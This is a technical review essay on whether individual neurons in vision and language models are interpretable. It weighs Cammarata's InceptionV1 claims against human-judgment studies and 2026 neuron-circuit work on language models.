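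Ten interpretable neurons can also carry more than ten features, for example if later layers can still work out a curve's orientation from the pattern across all ten. Ruling this out would require measuring what later layers can still distinguish and how much accuracy the network lost.

The same experiment led Cammarata to criticise sparse autoencoders. 雷峰网 reports that the features an autoencoder extracted responded several times more broadly than the original neurons, and suggests that such features may be artefacts of the method. Gorton, by contrast, had found that autoencoders split some neurons in the ordinary 3b into more specific features. An autoencoder's settings strongly affect how broad its features are, so neither result generalises easily.

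### Recursive generalization

When Cammarata retrained the original InceptionV1, some individual neurons still responded to very different things. He explains these neurons by what he calls recursive generalization. A neuron starts with one subject, extends to things that resemble it, and then extends to things that resemble those, so the last subject may have nothing in common with the first.

雷峰网 gives an example from vision of a neuron that at first responds only to fields of rapeseed, which has bright yellow flowers. It then starts responding to other yellow things, to round objects that share the flowers' shape, to animals that appear in flower fields, such as dogs, and eventually to green broccoli. Someone who saw only the rapeseed and the broccoli might call the neuron polysemantic.

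Cammarata traces the idea to a little-noticed passage in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, the 2021 study of CLIP. The paper also describes a neuron for the television series *Friends* that responds to Jennifer Aniston, one of its actors. Cammarata had not watched neurons change during training at the time, but he has since followed the hardest-to-interpret neurons he could find in the retrained InceptionV1. He reports that they were starting to respond to reasonably related concepts.

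The subjects that activate such a neuron form a chain in which only neighbouring links need to have something in common, whereas all the facets of a multifaceted neuron, such as the grocery-store neuron, belong to one concept.

Telling recursive generalization from superposition is harder, mainly because people are good at finding links. Rapeseed and broccoli are closely related plants with similar clusters of buds, so one could connect them directly, without the dogs. If several plausible stories fit the same neuron, finding one is weak evidence. A fair test would give judges a mix of subject pairs that share a neuron and pairs drawn at random, without telling them which are which, and ask them to find a chain linking the two subjects in each pair. If recursive generalization is right, the chains should be shorter or more convincing for the pairs that share a neuron.

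Snapshots from training provide a better test because they show the order of events. If a neuron adds subjects through a chain of related ones, it should respond to yellow objects before it responds to broccoli. In Lecomte and colleagues' model of chance collisions, both subjects are most strongly linked to the same neuron from the start, so no intermediate subject is necessary. Under superposition, the neuron could start responding to the second subject at any time, and the main requirement is that the two subjects rarely appear together.

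But recursive generalization and superposition could both occur in the same layer. Recursive generalization explains which things come to share a neuron, whereas superposition, as Shi and colleagues define it, depends on whether a decoder can recover the overlapping features. A neuron that responds to rapeseed could gradually extend its response to broccoli, while other neurons' activations let later layers distinguish the two. The layer could still represent more features than it has neurons, with related features sharing a neuron instead of arbitrary ones. This would help anyone who wants to read neurons directly, but it wouldn't show that superposition is absent.

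### What people can predict about newer networks

Cammarata's results suggest that newer designs are easier to understand, and 雷峰网 reports him saying that better models are generally easier to interpret. Experiments with ordinary participants have not shown this.

The largest comparison of neurons is by Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They tested 80 units in each of nine image networks, including GoogLeNet (InceptionV1). The task was to choose which of two new pictures belongs with those that strongly excite a unit. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. Colin and colleagues later used the same task to compare neurons with dictionary directions.

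Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in this kind of test. They replaced the strongly exciting pictures with ones from the middle of the ranking (25,000th out of 50,000), which carry almost no information about the unit. Participants should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on the vision transformer ViT-B/32, apparently by working out what the unit was not about. ResNet-50 had scored higher in the original 2023 study, 83% to 80%, but that is only about 23 points above its new baseline, compared with about 27 for the transformer. Small differences between networks in the original study therefore don't mean much.

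Colin and colleagues designed two tasks without this loophole. In both, participants see a picture optimised to activate a feature and nine photographs that strongly activate it, with heatmaps showing where it is active. In one task they then click where they expect the feature to be active in a new photograph, and in the other they describe the feature in their own words.

The score for a click depends on how much of the picture has a lower value in the heatmap. If $p$ is that fraction at the clicked point and $p_\mu$ is the fraction for the heatmap's average value, a click above the average scores

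$$s = 0.5 + 0.5\,\frac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu}.$$

If 70% of the picture lies below the average value, a click on a point with a higher value than 85% of the picture scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15/0.3 = 0.75. A click on a point with exactly the average value scores 0.5, which counts as chance whether the feature is active in one small spot or over half the picture.

The researchers applied the tasks to six vision transformers and analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people. Two networks had been trained on ImageNet labels. The other four were foundation models, large general-purpose networks trained on captions or without labels. The larger label-trained network had the highest median click score, 86 out of 100. CLIP and DINOv3 scored about 80, and SigLIP and DINOv2 about 71. People's descriptions of the larger label-trained network's features also fitted the pictures better and agreed more with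 each other. Interpretability did not correlate with performance on any benchmark they examined, though six networks are too few to exclude a moderate correlation. Features were easier to interpret in networks where they were active in small, well-defined areas.

These studies conflict with Cammarata's result less directly than their conclusions suggest, because they measure different things.

| Study | What people judged | Where in the network | Test |
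|---|---|---|---|
| Cammarata | neurons | last layer, for the 99% to 100% figure | finding a clear explanation |
| Zimmermann and colleagues | mostly single neurons or channels | several layers | choosing the picture that excites the unit |
| Colin and colleagues | features from sparse autoencoders | last layer | clicking on the feature or describing it |

Choosing between two pictures doesn't test whether a neuron is mixed. If the example pictures show cats and cars and one of the new pictures shows a cat, a participant can answer correctly without knowing what cats and cars have in common. A neuron that detects frontal symmetry has a single meaning, but a participant who spends a few seconds on it may miss the pattern. Cammarata had months to study the neurons, with better visualisations and automated help, so he could be right that they have clear explanations even if most people don't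 find them quickly.

The 2026 study tests features from an autoencoder, so a low score might reflect a poor autoencoder rather than a confusing network. Anyone who accepts Cammarata's criticism of autoencoders has reason to discount the study as evidence about neurons. The same group's earlier experiments are harder to discount, because they compared neurons with learned directions in the same layers, and participants did better with the learned directions. But those experiments used ResNet50 and VGG16, not the redesigned network in which Cammarata found his cleanest neurons.

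Participants felt most confident about DINOv2, although its features ranked last on clicks and on agreement between descriptions. Colin and colleagues conclude that a network can feel more interpretable than it is. A claim that neurons are "easily interpretable" therefore needs a test against new pictures if it rests on a feeling of understanding, whether a participant's or an expert's. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, later work from Zimmermann's group, offers a way to run such tests on many units by replacing human answers with a measure of how similar pictures look. According to Colin and colleagues' summary, networks differ on that measure mainly because of a minority of very uninterpretable units. That minority should almost vanish from the last layer of a redesigned network if at least 99% of the neurons there are clean.

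### Objections and follow-up work

The essay drew both enthusiasm and criticism. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, includes objections from other researchers. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that it gives the public an unrealistic picture of a field that understands less than 0.01% of what goes on inside top models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture.

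Hilton's and Nanda's objections concern what the essay means for interpretability as a whole. Even if each neuron in a network represented a single feature, we could still understand little of the network, because we would also have to explain how thousands of neurons work together. Potts's objection applies more directly to the vision evidence. The V shape and the frontal symmetry are specific, testable proposals, but they have not yet been tested in the way the curve detectors were.

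Cammarata conceded that some people had taken his claims too far, and that it remains open how much combinations of neurons matter. The second point matters a great deal for whether features align with neurons, because if later layers rely on combinations, features can lie in directions between neurons even when every neuron has a clear description.

The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work. Goodfire's commercial stake in the result makes checks by outsiders more valuable.

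Most of the technical follow-up in November 2026 moved to language models. Tigges and colleagues published their companion paper, and Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, also reported results that favour studying neurons. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) disputed how far the companion paper's findings extend to other models. None of this work repeats the InceptionV1 experiments, and it cannot replace them because a language model's neurons work alongside a residual stream, which the original InceptionV1 lacks.

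## The same question tested on neurons in language models

Researchers extended the case against single neurons from image networks to language models. Superposition became the standard explanation for neurons that respond to unrelated pieces of text, and researchers adopted sparse autoencoders as the standard remedy. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still attributes such neurons to superposition. But in 2026 several teams retested language models' neurons with better tools and far more text.

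In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write a short explanation for each of about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2. They scored each explanation by how well a model could use it to predict the neuron's activations. Only 5,203 neurons, less than 2%, had an explanation that fitted well. A low score could mean that a neuron has no short description, or only that GPT-4 failed to find it. *Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* found that learned features scored better than neurons on a similar measure. The features still seemed significantly better without their bias term, which removes weak activations and might have explained the advantage.

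### Where a transformer's neurons are

The neurons in these studies belong to a transformer's MLP layers. An MLP layer reads the residual stream $x$, computes a value $h_j$ for each neuron, and adds the result back to the stream. In many current models, each neuron multiplies two numbers:

$$h_j = \mathrm{SiLU}(g_j \cdot x)\,(u_j \cdot x), \qquad \text{output} = \sum_j h_j w_j.$$

The vectors $g_j$, $u_j$ and $w_j$ are fixed after training. SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU, so the first factor acts as a gate that is nearly closed when $g_j \cdot x$ is far below zero. When the gate is open, the second factor can have either sign, so the neuron can add a positive or negative multiple of $w_j$.

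The activation function acts on each neuron separately, so the values $h_j$ have a privileged basis, but the layer's output does not. If only one neuron is active, at strength 1, and its $w_j$ is (0.71, 0.71), both output coordinates are 0.71, so a single neuron's output looks like a mixture.

### Tracing a computation through neurons

This difference matters because earlier work had used the output coordinates when it compared "neurons" with sparse autoencoders. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, repeated the comparison with the values $h_j$. They looked for the smallest circuit that makes Llama 3.1 8B choose a verb that agrees with its subject:

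1. They took 300 pairs of phrases such as "The parents", which calls for "are", and "The parent", which calls for "is".
2. They scored each neuron by multiplying the change in its activation between the two phrases by the effect of a small change in that activation on the model's preference for the right verb.
3. They kept the neurons with the highest scores and set all the others to their average values.
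4. They tested the reduced model on 40 new pairs.

If $m$ is the preference for the right verb, the faithfulness of a circuit is

$$\frac{m(\text{circuit only}) - m(\text{everything averaged})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{everything averaged})}.$$

Faithfulness is 0.95 when the values are 3.8 for the circuit, 4 for the full model and 0 for the model with everything averaged. The researchers also averaged the circuit and kept the rest, which should leave almost no preference.

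Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output coordinates, but still somewhat larger than circuits made of autoencoder features. Arora and colleagues then changed how they estimated effects in step 2. The usual method averages the effect over several points between the two phrases and is noisy in deep models. Their replacement, RelP, treats the network as linear around one input. With RelP, about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores, which matched the autoencoder features.

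Much of the neurons' apparent disadvantage came from examining the wrong part of the model, and the rest came from a noisy estimate. But a small circuit can still contain neurons that respond to several unrelated things. A neuron that detects plural subjects might also respond to chemical formulas, and a benchmark about verbs would not reveal this.

Arora and colleagues also traced how the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 neurons with a large effect on the answer and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These neurons formed groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states. The experiment shows that some neurons have the role their description suggests, but it provides little evidence about the other 234 because the team chose the 23 by hand.

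In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched for groups of neurons without choosing tasks in advance. They recorded which neurons in each layer most affected the next word for ten million prompts, then looked for neurons that appeared together unusually often. One group of six neurons in six layers makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. Removing these six changed the predictions drastically (a median KL divergence of 4.99, where 0 means no change). The predictions hardly changed (0.053) when they kept the six, plus four neurons that matter for many kinds of prompt, and removed the other 86,000 or so in those layers.

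Groups of up to 128 neurons could account for the contribution of at least one layer on only 10.3% of new prompts, and of at least 12 layers on only 3.3%. Shilov and colleagues leave open whether the remaining prompts need computations spread over more neurons or whether their search missed suitable groups.

Removing neurons can also give a false impression of what they represent. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, chose 12 neurons that seemed important when the small model Qwen3-0.6B answered questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. But replacing the chosen neurons' values with their values from other capital questions also did almost nothing. The neurons were about equally active for every question, so zeroing them removed a constant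 that the model relies on, and apparently no information about any particular city. This criticism applies less to the "an" group, because 99.7% of the prompts on which the full group passed the tests ended in "an".

Yavuz then tried to reproduce a demonstration from Cammarata's essay, in which removing 18 neurons changed a model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz tested a range of similar riddles on three other models and changed the answer in 28 cases by copying activations from a simpler question into groups of 12 neurons. In 17 of those cases, two subsets with no neurons in common were each enough to change the answer. So when one group of neurons controls an answer, another group often could too.

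### Grouping a neuron's activations by their circuits

Tigges and colleagues asked how many different functions a neuron serves. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token (a word or part of a word) to a few small groups of neurons called experts.

They first tested how much weak activations matter. The experts chosen for a token have 4,096 neurons between them, and the researchers set all but the 320 most active ones to zero. The loss rose by only 2.9%. This doesn't show that the model could do without the other 92%, because the neurons kept differ from token to token. But it partly addresses a concern raised by the curve detectors in InceptionV1, whose strong activations had a clear meaning but whose weak ones were hard to judge. What weak activations respond to matters less if the model predicts almost as well without them.

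Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons had caused each strong activation and which later neurons used it. They then grouped activations with similar circuits into "modes". PURE had split image neurons in a similar way, but using only their inputs. Most of the language-model neurons had a single mode, or one whose effect far outweighed the others. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

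How many modes a neuron has depends on how similar two circuits must be to count as one, so the number means little without a comparison. Tigges and colleagues include random directions, which are random mixtures of neurons, as baselines. If these also tended to have one dominant mode, the pattern would come from the grouping method. Weighting modes by their effect makes the criterion more lenient than the one applied to InceptionV1. For example, a neuron that responds mostly to cats and occasionally to cars could count as having essentially one function.

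In the last part of the study, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which had to pass three tests:

- A judge model used the description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy.
- A simulation of the neuron's strong activations, based on the description, repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by ablating the neuron.
- Text written from the description activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens.

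The simulation is the most demanding of these tests, because it has to get the strength right on each token. Telling active passages from random text is much easier. A judge who reads "Colorado or tornadoes" can do well even though the neuron has two subjects, because a random passage will rarely mention either. The tests therefore show that neurons are predictable, which is useful, but a predictable neuron can still respond to more than one subject. The 95% can't be compared with the 2% from 2023, because the older score measured how closely predicted activations followed the real ones. The same tests would be worth running on an untrained model, since Heap and colleagues found that autoencoder features from random networks can score about as well as those from trained ones.

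### Judging a neuron by what it adds

The equation for an MLP layer shows that neuron $j$ can only add a multiple of a fixed vector $w_j$ to the residual stream, whatever activates it. Shone and Dunlap therefore interpreted neurons in a different way, by looking at what this vector does to the output.

They read the vectors with a tool called the J-lens, which shows which words a vector promotes. It estimates how a change in the residual stream at one layer would affect the output, then averages the estimate over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, point out that very noisy estimates from some positions corrupt this average.

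One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for a question about password-cracking software and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it promotes the word "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the evangelist. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged only by these inputs, and an automatic description of its inputs doesn't mention John.

In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, though most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

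The 1% figure is informative because a neuron's vector need not represent a single concept. The neuron's direct contribution always lies along one line, so its consistency is guaranteed, but the vector could still point halfway between "cat" and "car". The J-lens should then show both. However, the J-lens translates vectors into words, so it may miss a second concept that has no obvious word.

Linsefors would expect low mixing at this point in the network. She argues that the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do, and that the drawbacks of correcting the errors from superposition in the neurons would probably outweigh the benefits. She also points to a method for splitting a model's weights into components, which found fewer active components in the MLP layers than there are neurons. That count depends on the method, but finding many more components than neurons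 would have counted against her view.

A more basic objection is that a vector may not have a single meaning. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. He also found pairs of vectors that each steer towards one task on their own but towards an unrelated task when added together. Black and colleagues had raised the same possibility for image networks, where scaling an activation vector changed the predicted class. Hewitt trained his vectors to produce this effect, so they show that it can happen, not that it happens in ordinary neurons. Still, because it can happen, reading $w_j$ at only one strength isn't enough to establish what it means.

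Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons by their inputs and effects and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Their output vectors steered a model about as well as trained methods did. Because these neurons were selected, the results don't show what a typical neuron is like.

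### How many neurons, and on which text

The sparsity result of Tigges and colleagues came from one model. inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. In four families of dense models, which have no router, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

| Family | Size of model | Neurons needed per token |
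|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion weights | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, both well above the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept. Part of the difference arises because their count excludes an always-active expert that they left untouched. With that expert included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, although ranking all the neurons together reduces the share needed to 12%.

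The rising numbers are a problem for explaining a whole prediction neuron by neuron. They are not evidence that the neurons are mixed, since a larger model may use more clean neurons. The comparison also puts large models at a slight disadvantage, because their loss starts lower and a 2.9% rise therefore allows a smaller absolute increase.

In mixture-of-experts models, neurons in experts look unusually selective because their strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens. In two such models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with k-means instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore came from sorting the text before the neurons received it. It is unknown whether this holds for the model that Tigges and colleagues used, because its router depends much less on which token it receives.

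testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, argues that any such result depends on the text researchers use. The post asks for tests on gibberish, on patterns the model has to learn from the prompt, on system prompts and on attempts to get around a model's safeguards. This is a fair request. A neuron can look clean only because its second subject never comes up. Shilov and colleagues, for example, drew their main data from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text, where attacks on a chatbot would be rare. The post reports no experiments, however, so it identifies a gap without showing that neurons look worse on unusual text.

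### Whether effects answer the original objection

The 2026 studies partly change the question. *Zoom In* called neuron 4e:55 polysemantic because both cats and cars activate it. Tigges and colleagues, like Shone and Dunlap, give more weight to an activation's effects. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), which studies how to evaluate descriptions of neurons, makes the same distinction and adds that rigorously testing descriptions of effects will require different methods.

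A neuron can meet either criterion without meeting the other. The "John" neuron has one effect but unrelated triggers. The CLIP neurons that push the output towards both ships and cars may have related triggers but unrelated effects.

Part of the original objection was that mixed neurons make the weights between them hard to interpret. Looking at a neuron's effects solves this problem only for its outgoing weights. If a neuron always promotes "John", its outgoing weights have a clear meaning whatever made it active, but its incoming weights are as hard to interpret as before. Someone who wants to know why the model was about to write "John" still has to find out whether the prompt concerned passwords or the Bible.

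Modes help with the incoming side because they show which circuit caused a particular activation. But this explains a neuron only one input at a time, whereas researchers in 2020 had hoped to read from the weights what a network would do with any input. The new criterion therefore answers the objection for someone who wants to explain or steer an output, but it replaces the question of whether each neuron responds to one thing with a different question.

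*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* argues that much of the disagreement comes from treating such criteria as equivalent. It defines a unit as monosemantic if the unit corresponds to a single causally relevant variable in the computation and splitting it further would not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. The "John" neuron meets this definition if the goal is to explain which word comes next. It arguably does not if the goal is to explain how the model recalls facts about software and about the Bible, because separating the two cases would then improve the explanation.

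A gated neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata estimates that about 90% of these "poles" in language models have one main function. If a neuron is positive for one subject and negative for an unrelated one, both poles count toward that 90%. Yet the toy models of Elhage and colleagues stored more features than they had dimensions by placing two features at opposite ends of one dimension. Counting poles makes sense for interpreting a network, but it can hide this simplest kind of superposition.

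### What carries over to image networks

Counting poles is irrelevant to InceptionV1 because its ReLU neurons are never negative. Interpreting a neuron by its output vector is also harder in InceptionV1. The neuron's fixed outgoing weights lead into the next layer's ReLU and then through every later block, so one average linear map is a poor guide to the final effect. This method is better suited to ConvNeXt and vision transformers, where each MLP neuron adds a vector to a residual stream. One could interpret these vectors by the image classes they promote.

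Finding mixed coordinates in the residual stream of a vision transformer does not show that the neurons inside its MLP layers are mixed. Similarly, the weakly shared axes that de Varda and colleagues found in language models were coordinates of the residual stream, so that result does not show that MLP neurons are also weakly shared.

Measuring the effects of 4e:55 would give a test that does not depend on anyone's idea of a V shape. One could remove the neuron while the network processes photographs of cats, and then of cars, and record which class scores change. If the neuron helps cat classes on cat pictures and car classes on car pictures, later layers must be using other neurons to tell the two cases apart. If it changes the scores in the same way for both, it has one effect even though it responds to two subjects. Besides setting the neuron to zero, one could easily add Yavuz's control,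 which replaces the neuron's value with the one it takes on other pictures of the same kind.

The point about datasets may matter even more for vision. ImageNet contains few diagrams, medical scans or satellite pictures. Cammarata's figure of 99% to 100% could fall if judges looked at what the same neurons respond to in pictures unlike those in the training set.
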